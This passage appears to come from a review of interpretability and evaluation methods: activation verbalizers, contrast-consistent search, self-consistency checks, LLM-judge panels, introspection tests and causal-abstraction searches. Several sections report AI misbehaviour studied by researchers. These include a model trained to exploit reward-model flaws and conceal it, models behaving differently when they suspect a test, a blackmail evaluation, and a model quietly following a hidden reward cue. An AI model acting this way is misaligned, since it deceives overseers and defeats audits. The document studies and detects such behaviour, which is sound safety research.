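Anyone can check those accounts against the conversation, so an NLA would be more useful if it revealed something the conversation does not. Denamganaï tested one such case, asking whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. A simple classifier could extract this information from the activation. The NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint, and language models that read them recovered little of the information.

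### Answering from the input alone

A description can also be accurate without revealing anything about the target model, if the verbalizer works out the input and adds its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, examined this in Patchscopes and LIT, two older methods for turning activations into text. In a standard benchmark for these methods, the verbalizer answers factual questions, such as what a country's currency is, using activations from text that mentions the country. The researchers gave the same questions to a model that saw only the text.

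| Average accuracy | Text only, no activations | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.27 |

Neither method beat the text-only model on average, so a good score on this benchmark is not evidence that a method extracts anything from the activations that isn't already in the input.

Li and colleagues then built a test whose answers could not be worked out from the text. They trained a target model on biographies of invented people, with invented countries, foods and games, and asked the verbalizers about these people. Both methods scored zero on all six kinds of question. In a further test on a similar dataset, the verbalizer had learned the biographies but the target model had not, and the methods gave the answers in the biographies 12% to 50% of the time. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so some of these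 were probably lucky guesses, but even those relied on the verbalizer's knowledge of the options.

These experiments did not include NLAs, whose verbalizers start as copies of the target, with the same knowledge. But a similar doubt applies to some of the evidence for NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tests, including one about a user's traits, to show that descriptions become more informative during training. They point out that a language model given the whole input would probably do well on all five. They use the tests only to compare NLAs, mainly at different stages of training.

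Bazzani and Mossing chose questions that Qwen3-8B struggles to answer from the text, such as the age group of a blogger, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. They worded each question in 32 ways. For almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of a few activations than when it read the document. The descriptions therefore contained information that Qwen had extracted from the text but could not report when asked. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so an auditor with a stronger model would not have needed an NLA for these questions.

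### Anthropic's tests on real and planted behaviour

The most important use of NLAs so far is to detect evaluation awareness, meaning that a model treats a situation as a test. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could pass every safety evaluation and still misbehave later. Nobody can observe directly what a model believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the conditions and predicted how the NLA's output would respond. They took 50 random tokens from each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses and counted a transcript as aware if the description of any one of them referred to a test. They made three comparisons:

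- *Tests against real use.* The NLA flagged 2 of 50 real coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned being tested.
- *Steering.* The team added a vector to the model's activations that they had computed from prompts telling it that it was being tested. On all six evaluations they tried, adding the vector raised the measured awareness and subtracting it lowered it.
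- *Realism.* Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more like real requests. One exam question in chemistry became a message from someone who had just run the experiment. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were within the noise.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the NLA indicated awareness on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary Claude conversations.

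The predictions could have been wrong, and a verbalizer that mentioned tests at random would not have produced this pattern. But the results do not show how many aware responses the method misses. On an evaluation in which Claude can blackmail an engineer, the NLA detected awareness less often than the model stated it openly. One reason is that 50 tokens cover little of a long response, but even tokens right beside the model's statement had descriptions that did not mention awareness.

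Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state differs between tests and real use, but they deny that the comparisons show that this state is a belief about being tested. A state that represented artificial-sounding prompts or the format of a benchmark would also be more common in evaluations and would weaken when the prompts became more realistic. This objection applies less to the steering result, because steering doesn't change the prompts. But adding a vector for "testing" to the activations would probably make the verbalizer write about tests regardless of what the model believed.

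Editing a description tests more directly whether its content matters to the model. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a couplet, the NLA's description suggested that the model planned to end the line with "rabbit". The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation, and the line ended with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. The added vector might simply have made the model more likely to say "mouse", so this is limited evidence that the model had a plan.

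A second experiment avoids that problem. The system prompt said that even numbers would earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd one, and the model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than with a random vector, although the edit named no number. The original behaviour was fragile, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. Šekrst and Geld agree that the state influenced the choice, but argue that the state could be a representation of the instructions, or a leaning towards one kind of answer, rather than a belief.

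In other cases, researchers have used an NLA to find facts they could confirm. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, as if the user were really a Russian speaker. The team therefore suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated reply, and they later found such examples. They probably wouldn't have found a fault that matched so closely if the descriptions had been unrelated to the cause.

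Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs on a model with a planted objective. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit the flaws of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to hide this. It had learned about these flaws from documents describing a fictional Oxford study. An AI auditor then had to find the motive behind the model's odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. Without access to the training data, auditors with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, while those without one, including auditors with SAEs, succeeded less than 3%.

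The audit is good evidence that NLAs can help, but the verbalizer may have had the kind of advantage that Li and colleagues describe. It started as a copy of the altered model, so it had already learned about the fictional study and might have reported its own knowledge. NLAs for a later layer did not mention reward models, which is some evidence against this. If the verbalizer had relied only on its own knowledge, the choice of layer should have made little difference.

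Auditors with an NLA also missed the objective at least 85% of the time, so finding nothing is weak evidence of safety. Suppose an auditor who never reports a nonexistent objective thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has one. After an unsuccessful search, the auditor should still put the chance at about 46%.

Šekrst and Geld see a wider problem with the advice to treat NLA descriptions as hypotheses and check them by other methods. Such methods exist for ordinary behaviour, such as replying in the wrong language, but the truth about hidden objectives and strategic deception is known only when researchers have planted them. They suggest testing a claim about what an activation does by editing the claim, as in the reward experiment. If the edit does not affect the reconstruction, the score does not support the claim. If it does, researchers can steer the model with the difference between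 the two reconstructions and see whether the model behaves as the claim predicts.

### Longer training and current use

Training an NLA for longer can raise its explained variance without making it more useful for audits. Bazzani and Mossing followed 12 NLAs through 500 rounds of joint training and tested them on tasks with known answers. Every score improved sharply in the first 100 rounds. After that, some kept rising, others levelled off, and two fell even as reconstruction continued to improve. One of those two was the test of a book's historical period. The other checked whether descriptions mentioned a plausible method for a mathematics problem that the model had answered without writing out any steps.

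One possible reason is that a description has limited space. If stating the method behind an answer helps the reconstructor less than another quotation from the text, further training will favour the quotation. A rise in explained variance was a fairly good sign early in training that an NLA was becoming more useful for audits, but a poor one later, as Goodhart's law would predict.

Bazzani and Mossing also tried rewarding accuracy directly, using a language model to check claims against the text. When they applied this reward throughout training, it reduced false claims mainly by making the descriptions vague. For example, one description named the genres in a music listing, while the supervised NLA's version referred to "alternative music style considerations". When they applied the reward only for 50 extra rounds at the end, it substantially improved accuracy with a much smaller increase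 in vagueness, but the NLAs became less sensitive to concepts that researchers had injected into the activations. The checker gave no credit for claims about the model's inner state because it could not verify them.

Bazzani and Mossing report that NLAs are already common in pre-release audits, including those of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8. According to Lindsey's December 2026 update, Anthropic also runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

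## Self-consistency checks

An NLA's verbalizer and reconstructor are trained together, so they can be consistent with each other even when the description is false. Other checks also rely on consistency, such as consistency among one model's answers or among several models' verdicts. Auditors like these checks because they can run them without an answer key, which nobody has for the hardest questions.

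If two of a model's answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong. But false answers can also be consistent, just as a suspect with a well-rehearsed false alibi can tell the same story every time.

Suppose a model gives probability p to a statement and q to its negation, and the correct probabilities are t and 1 − t. Whatever t is, the two errors satisfy

|p − t| + |q − (1 − t)| ≥ |p + q − 1|

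If a model gives 0.8 to "this code contains a bug" and 0.5 to "this code contains no bug", its errors add up to at least 0.3, and a tester can work this out without reading the code. If the model gives 1 and 0 instead, its answers are consistent and the minimum total error is 0. But if the code has no bug, the errors add up to 2.

Passing a self-consistency check is evidence that answers are correct only to the extent that false answers would tend to conflict. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a task where false answers did not conflict. Five people read pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and guessed which one the man had written. Their labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate on the test set, where random guessing would give 50%.

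### Contrast-consistent search

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to use consistency to find out what a language model knows, even when its output is false. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes/no question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researchers run the model on both texts and record an activation for each. They then subtract the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No", so that the last word no longer separates the two groups.

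They then train a linear probe, a simple formula that turns an activation into a probability that the text is true. Writing p⁺ for the probability of the "Yes" text and p⁻ for that of the "No" text, training minimises

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

averaged over all the pairs. The consistency term on the left is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always answering 0.5, so the confidence term on the right pushes one of the two probabilities towards 0. The training uses no correct answers. Burns and colleagues hoped that few features of a text other than its truth would satisfy both terms.

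Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was 71.2% accurate. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, and a classifier trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%. Another test used prompts that began with wrongly answered questions. The accuracy of one model's direct answers, UnifiedQA's, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%. This suggests that CCS can find knowledge that the output does not express. But prompts that began with correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so accuracy may have fallen because the extra text was unusual, not because the answers in it were wrong.

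### Why any yes/no feature passes

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss does not single out truth. Take any feature h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Let the probe assign

p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h

Both terms of the loss then vanish:

consistency term = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

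confidence term = min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

The confidence term is zero because one of h and 1 − h is always 0. To answer a question, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. Both equal h here, so the probe's answer is h. "Are cats mammals?" and "Are cats insects?" both have 14 letters, so the letter-counting probe answers yes to both, with full confidence and perfect consistency.

For 100 questions there are 2¹⁰⁰ such features, or about 10³⁰, and only one of them gives the correct answer to every question. They all have a loss of exactly 0, so a perfect loss is no evidence for the correct feature over any of the others (the likelihood ratio is 1). One of the others gives the wrong answer to every question. Burns and colleagues chose between a feature and its opposite by taking whichever was more accurate on the test set, although they also outline a way to choose without labels.

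The theorem shows that these probes exist, but training may not find them. A linear probe cannot compute most features of a question from an activation. But when activations have many more dimensions than there are training questions, it can fit almost any set of answers to those questions. Testing on new questions would probably reveal a probe that had memorised arbitrary answers, but not one that had found a real feature of the text other than its truth.

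### Distracting words and opinions

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether training finds other features. They added the word "Banana" to a random half of a set of film reviews and "Shed" to the rest. The probe was meant to sort the reviews into positive and negative. With activations from the language model Chinchilla, CCS and two other unsupervised methods identified the sentiment correctly only 50% of the time, which is chance. Many of the CCS probes instead sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word. A classifier trained with labels could still recover the sentiment, so the activations contained it, but the added word was more prominent.

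A more realistic experiment added a sentence saying that someone called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, with her opinion again chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have detected whether two words in the text matched, rather than her opinion itself, since either would give the same result.

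In another experiment, the prompt explained that Alice always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes reproduced her wrong answers about companies but were accurate on other topics. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, could not replicate this result on three other models.

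The experiments with Alice matter more than the one with random words, because language models need to predict what many kinds of people would write. A model may represent the views of a political party or of people who believe a superstition, and those views can be as consistent as the truth. Farquhar and colleagues therefore doubt that adding more consistency rules would solve the problem. They consider whether researchers could list all such sets of views and pick out the model's own knowledge if there were only a few, but they think there are probably many.

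### Whether truth stands out

Burns and colleagues suggest that CCS might work anyway because the two texts in a pair are almost identical. Once the effect of the last word is removed, the main remaining difference should be that one text is true and the other false. If so, a method that looks for the largest difference will find truth. They found that principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which data vary most, was 70.1% accurate when applied to the differences between paired activations, only about one percentage point below CCS.

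Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS and PCA gave the same answers more often than two equally accurate methods with independent errors would. They took this as a sign that the consistency condition does little, since PCA ignores it. But Laurito and colleagues show that the two methods reward similar things. Let X and Y be the positions of the "Yes" and "No" activations along some direction, each averaging zero after the subtraction step. Then

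variance of (X − Y) = average of X² + average of Y² − 2 × average of XY

The squared terms are large when a probe along that direction is confident. The last term adds to the variance when X and Y have opposite signs, as they do when the probe is consistent. A direction with high variance therefore tends to have a low CCS loss, whatever it represents.

*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) tested the two terms of the CCS loss separately. On five datasets where CCS works well, accuracy was 87–100% with the full loss, 81–100% with the confidence term alone, and only 60–70% with the consistency term alone. Consistency is easy to achieve along a direction in which the activations barely vary, because every probability is then close to 0.5. The confidence term favours directions with more variation, and truth was often one of these directions on the five datasets.

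On a dataset of everyday causes and effects, however, the most prominent difference was whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. CCS averaged 59% accuracy there, while the second most prominent direction predicted the correct answer 70% of the time. Schouten and Bloem's method also shows how much more prominent the leading direction is than the others. If several are about equally prominent, the pairs probably differ in more than truth. Unlike a low loss, this comparison can distinguish suitable datasets from unsuitable ones.

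Laurito and colleagues removed some distractions by grouping similar pairs and normalising each group separately. This raised the accuracy of CCS on texts with random added words from about 0.5 to 0.77. They say the method does not separate a model's knowledge from knowledge it attributes to a character.

Later methods have the same weakness. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of methods on school maths problems, each with two proposed solutions, one of them correct. When the prompt said that a character agreed with one solution, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct,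 nearly all the methods tracked the statements' political leaning more closely than their correctness.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* uses a related method that searches for a set of labels that are consistent and help predict one another. To show its limits, the researchers decided that the better of two poems was the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because consistency could not reveal the researchers' private standard.

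Burns and colleagues' evidence for CCS comes from its accuracy on questions with known answers. Extending it to other questions requires assuming that truth is prominent there too. Canavan and colleagues warn that failures could go unnoticed. People most want these methods for questions they cannot answer, where they cannot measure accuracy.

### Repeated samples and panels of graders

Developers can also ask a model the same question many times and take the majority answer. This removes random slips but not systematic errors. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) explains that a model's own error can become the majority answer. For example, if a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the majority of 101 samples will be right only about 2% of the time.

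A panel of different models should do better if the models make different mistakes. Suppose five graders each approve 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and half of all answers are right. The table compares graders that err independently with graders that always err together.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Majority verdict is correct | 94% | 80% |
| All five approve a right answer | 33% | 80% |
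| All five approve a wrong answer | 0.03% | 20% |
| Likelihood ratio of unanimous approval | 1,024 | 4 |
| Belief after unanimous approval | 99.9% | 80% |

Graders who always make the same errors provide no more information than one grader. They may still look more reliable than the independent graders, because they always agree, while the independent graders all agree only about a third of the time.

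Real panels fall somewhere in between. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates the number of independent votes a panel is worth as

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

where k is the number of graders and r is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine votes were worth 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of graders would be worth only 2.6.

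The panel of nine graders was 72.0% accurate, about the same as its best member. Kohli estimates that independent graders with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would produce less than one such case. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, well above the average grader's 68%, so unanimity was still evidence that a verdict was correct. But independent graders would have been right almost every time they all agreed.

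Some of these errors may be defensible, because Kohli's answer key is the majority view of 100 people and the sample deliberately includes many sentences on which people disagree. But that disagreement explained only 7% to 14% of the shortfall in accuracy. On a different task, choosing the better of two responses, the panel of nine models was far more accurate but still worth only about two votes.

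*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten graders were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. If that pattern continues, panels of more accurate graders will not necessarily be more independent.

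Models can agree with one another more than people do without being more accurate. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models diagnosed pupils' difficulties from maths tutoring conversations. The models agreed with one another more than two human raters did before the raters discussed their differences, but the models' majority verdict matched the final human labels no better than the best single model did. Letting models confer may not help either. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) reports that discussion led groups of some small models to agree confidently on false claims.

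*LLMs as a Jury* reaches a more favourable conclusion. Its models came from different families, and each solved the problem once without seeing the others' work. Choosing the answer that most of them reached beat both majority voting among one model's samples and a single model acting as verifier, by up to 20 percentage points on a mathematics competition. The type of question may explain part of the contrast with Kohli's result. Two models that go wrong in different ways will often still agree when there are only three possible labels, but seldom when the answer can be any of 1,000 whole numbers, as in the competition.

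### Models that grade their own work

A model that grades its own answers is likely to repeat the error that produced them. In *LLMs as a Jury*, a model scoring its own candidate solutions achieved about 0% of the gain available from always choosing the best one. A model may also show self-preference, a tendency to favour its own answers over equally good ones.

To separate self-preference from real differences in quality, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared each model's rankings of its own answers to medical questions with other models' rankings of the same answers. Every model ranked its own answers more favourably than outside judges did, and hiding who had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias. Models also favoured answers from their own family, but that calculation included each model's preference for itself. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026)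 tested pairs of different Qwen models, and the judge favoured the other Qwen model in 9 of 12 cases.

Judges might prefer any text they find predictable, which usually includes their own. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by comparing only outputs that each judge found highly predictable. On a scale where 1 means no self-preference, the score was 1.48 on a coding benchmark and 1.03 on a health benchmark. Predictability may therefore explain most of the effect in some settings and little of it in others.

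Other researchers think that many studies overstate self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a judge may choose its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it, and might just as easily choose another weak model's wrong answer. Self-preference is only the amount by which the judge chooses its own wrong answers more often than the other model's. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues had models judge selections instead of written text, so that writing style could not affect the result. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know the source. When the researchers labelled a selection as the judge's own, its score rose, even if the label was false.

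A developer who wants to fix the judge needs to know why it approves its own wrong answers, since hiding labels will not help a judge that cannot solve the problem. The cause matters less to an auditor reading the verdict, because if a model tends to approve its own wrong answers for any reason, its approval is weak evidence that an answer is right.

### Tests of introspection

Researchers have also tested whether a model's reports about itself agree with its activations. Accurate reports would be useful to auditors, but a model can produce them without introspecting. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that an introspective report must depend on internal states in a way that nobody could work out from the input alone. They also require the report to come from a representation of those states, not just from the ordinary processing that uses them.

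In one earlier experiment that Singh and colleagues re-examined, researchers had computed a label for each sentence from a model's own activations. The model saw some labelled examples and then predicted the labels of new sentences with some success. Singh and colleagues trained simple probes on the numbers that represent the words before the first layer processes them. These probes had no access to later activations but predicted the labels at least as well as the model did, so the model's success on the task was not evidence of introspection.

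*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a harder test by Lindsey. Researchers added a vector for a concept to a model's activations and asked whether the model noticed an injected "thought". Claude models sometimes did, with few false alarms. Singh and colleagues reproduced this pattern in two open models, then tested them again, changing only the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Both models often reported an injected thought again, and neither could reliably distinguish the two kinds of interference. The open models' success on the first test may show only that they can detect something unusual. Singh and colleagues could not run the new condition on the Claude models, and they do not conclude that the open models lack introspection.

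*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models trained to explain their own internal computations did so more accurately than other models trained to explain those same computations, even when the other models were more capable. The paper calls this advantage privileged access.

Singh and colleagues reply that the advantage follows from the architecture. A model already works with its own activations, whereas another model must first learn to translate them. If two models had identical activations except for a rotation in 4,096 dimensions, the outside model would have to learn that rotation from examples, and specifying it takes about 8.4 million numbers. The original model would need no translation, so it would have an advantage whether or not it could introspect. The paper's results fit this account, since models explained a target better the more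 they resembled it. The advantage is still a good practical reason to build an explainer from a copy of the target.

The argument from architecture applies less directly to explanations in ordinary language. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) asked models to explain their answers and tested how well other models could predict their behaviour from the explanations. A model's own explanations were more useful than those of different models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. One possible reason is that a model can work out what it would do in a similar case by starting to do it. Singh and colleagues would not count that as introspection, but an auditor who only wants to predict behaviour could still use it.

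Models do not always have this advantage. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites a study in which models judged their own sampling temperature no better than they judged other models' temperature. Sampling temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's output is.

For the best-controlled positive result that Singh and colleagues discuss, Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to make choices for 100 imaginary people, such as which flat to buy, using randomly chosen weights for the features of each option. The training data never stated the weights. The model's later reports had a correlation of 0.54 with the weights driving its choices, while reports from a model without the training had almost none. The model could not have guessed random weights from common sense, so its reports reflected something it had learned about its own choices. However, it may have recalled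 a stored fact rather than observed a decision as it happened.

### Using consistency to find faults

Consistency checks are most useful for finding failures. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applies them to tasks where people cannot judge whether an answer is correct. The researchers found that a chess engine gave opposing evaluations of equivalent positions. At least one evaluation had to be wrong, and they could tell this without playing better than the engine.

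They also asked GPT-4 to forecast sports records. A record for the fastest time can only fall, so if a model predicts 9.5 seconds for one year and 9.6 seconds for a later one, it has made a mistake that can be found before the races are run. Some of GPT-4's forecasts both fell and rose over time.

These tests depend on the consistency rule being right. The rules of chess guarantee that equivalent positions have the same value, but consistency rules for legal decisions are less certain. Fluri and colleagues found that an AI judge denied a defendant bail, then granted it when the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record. Almost any lawyer would call that an error, but that conclusion rests on a judgement about how bail should work, not on logic alone.

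A contradiction does not show which answer is wrong, so someone still has to investigate. Finding no contradictions is strong evidence against a fault only if that fault would have produced them. If a chess engine undervalued every bishop by the same amount, it could give equivalent positions identical evaluations and still play badly. Similarly, GPT-4's forecasts of running times would pass the test if they fell steadily, even towards a time that no runner will reach. Training a model to be consistent could also remove contradictions without correcting the errors behind them.

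## Mechanisms found by searching for a fit

Researchers often propose that a network tracks some concept or follows some procedure, then search its activations for a place where the proposal fits. If the search is flexible enough, it will find a fit whether or not the proposal is true. Contrast-consistent search has this problem because any yes/no feature can satisfy its loss. A search can be too flexible even when it uses correct answers, or changes the activations and measures the effect on the output.

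### Probes and control tasks

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a network's activations. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether an accurate probe shows that the activations encode the property, or only that the probe has learned the task. If an activation preserves everything about the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it.

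To measure this freedom, they gave probes a real task and a control task. The real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they assigned every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so "cat" might be a verb wherever it appeared. The language model, ELMo, could not have learned these labels, so the probe had to memorise them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

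| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer added 0.1 points of accuracy on the real task and 21.6 on the random one. These accuracies were measured on sentences outside the training set, but that alone would not have exposed the memorising, because the same words appear again in new sentences. Dropout, a common remedy for overfitting, did not reliably help.

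Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse a conclusion. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4). They may be more accurate on the first layer simply because it makes it easier to tell which word is present.

Later work found faults in the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the task gives "love" the same label whether it is a noun or a verb, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation and the task hardly resembles language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels fell substantially when the activations came from a random network. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, so selectivity does not measure only the probe's freedom to fit arbitrary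 labels.

A control is most useful when it targets a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to separate successful from failed activations taken from a model's written reasoning. A probe could do fairly well just by detecting an activation's position in the reasoning, so the paper also trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. The real probes did better than the controls in all 50 comparisons.

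A network may not use what a probe detects, even when the probe is selective, so researchers also test proposed mechanisms by changing the activations.

### Swapping internal states

Suppose someone proposes that a language model adds two-digit numbers the way children learn to, by adding the ones, noting whether there is a 1 to carry, then adding the tens and the carry. For 27 + 64, the carry is 1 and the answer is 91. For 18 + 11, the carry is 0, and using that carry in 27 + 64 gives 81. If the model follows this algorithm, replacing the part of its activation that represents the carry in 27 + 64 with the same part from 18 + 11 should also change its answer to 81.

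An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if every such swap changes both outputs alike. To carry out a swap, researchers need to know which part of the activation stands for the carry. They use an alignment map, φ, a reversible function that rewrites the activation as another list of the same length, with certain entries assigned to the algorithm's variables. A swap then takes four steps:

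1. Run the network on both inputs and record the two activations.
2. Apply φ to each.
3. Replace the carry entry from the first input with the one from the second.
4. Apply φ in reverse to get an activation, and let the network finish from there.

Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer. The standard method, distributed alignment search, trains φ so that the swaps produce those answers. It normally restricts φ to rotations, on the assumption that networks store variables along directions, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require that restriction.

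### Why any algorithm can fit

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if φ can be any reversible function, a perfect map exists between any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions. The proof depends mainly on two of them:

- *Injectivity:* different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so an activation always identifies its input.
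- *Surjectivity:* at every layer, each possible answer has some activation that makes the network give it.

The other conditions are that the inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can, that the network has room for the algorithm's variables, and that the network solves the task. Sutter and colleagues prove that, without rounding, transformers with random initial weights are almost surely injective. Surjectivity can fail because some language models cannot produce every token, but this seems rare.

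A small example shows how the proof works. A network receives two bits and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Here are two algorithms for the task:

- Algorithm A sets v to 1 if at least one bit is 1. It outputs 1 if v is 1 and the bits are not both 1.
- Algorithm B copies the first bit into v. It outputs 1 if v differs from the second bit.

There are four possible inputs. Let φ map their activations to the pairs (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4), and let the first number stand for v. Either number alone identifies the input. A swap produces a mixed pair such as (1, 2), which never occurs when the network runs normally. The inverse of φ must map each mixed pair to some activation, and whoever builds φ is free to choose an unused one that makes the network give the answer the algorithm requires. Surjectivity ensures that such an activation exists.

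The table shows the required answers when the network is processing the input 01.

| v comes from input | Algorithm A requires | Algorithm B requires |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 |

Algorithms A and B disagree on 7 of the 12 possible swaps. Yet one map makes the network agree with A on every swap, and another makes the same network agree with B on every swap. This is possible because both inputs can be recovered from a mixed pair, so a map can store the required answer for every swap. Since the map supplies the algorithm, a perfect score is equally likely under A and B, which means a likelihood ratio of 1.

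### What the search finds in practice

The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that training will find it. Sutter and colleagues tested whether it would, using three kinds of map. The simplest could only pick out individual neurons, the second could rotate the activations, and the most flexible was a reversible neural network.

One task was to judge whether the objects matched in both of two pairs or in neither. With rotations, an algorithm that first compares the objects within each pair fitted a small trained network much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones. This seemed to show where the network kept the results of the comparisons. With the flexible maps, the fit was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer suggested a location. The most flexible map scored over 80% even on a network with random weights.

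Another task used sentences such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave the milk to", where the next word should be "Anna". The proposed algorithm has a variable for the order in which the names appear. Flexible maps fitted this algorithm almost perfectly to randomly initialised Pythia models of every size tested. Trained versions of the two smallest models, which never learned the task, fitted less well than their random counterparts. For the largest model, an eight-layer map fitted the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training, even though the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. Rotations followed the model's progress more closely but sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that even a rotation can learn part of a task.

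The search sometimes failed. Another algorithm for the pairs task copies the first object before computing the answer, and every kind of map scored about 50% on it. Further experiments suggest that the flexible map was too small for the search to find a fit. A low score can therefore result from a weak search rather than a false proposal.

### Many explanations of one small network

Freedom in the search can also come from sources other than flexible maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to list the candidate explanations, and matched each variable to whole neurons without any rotation. They asked whether the explanations were identifiable, meaning that no incompatible explanation meets the same standards equally well on the available data. Two explanations of the same behaviour are incompatible if they propose different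 algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

One of their networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed the same two-bit function as the example above. They explained it in two ways:

- *Circuit first.* They looked for parts of the network that could do the task alone, then for logic gates consistent with the neurons in each part. They found 85 circuits that made no errors, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations.
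- *Algorithm first.* They took two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that behaved like their variables under swaps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first method and from 8 to 3,700 for the other method. None of the networks had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four functions.

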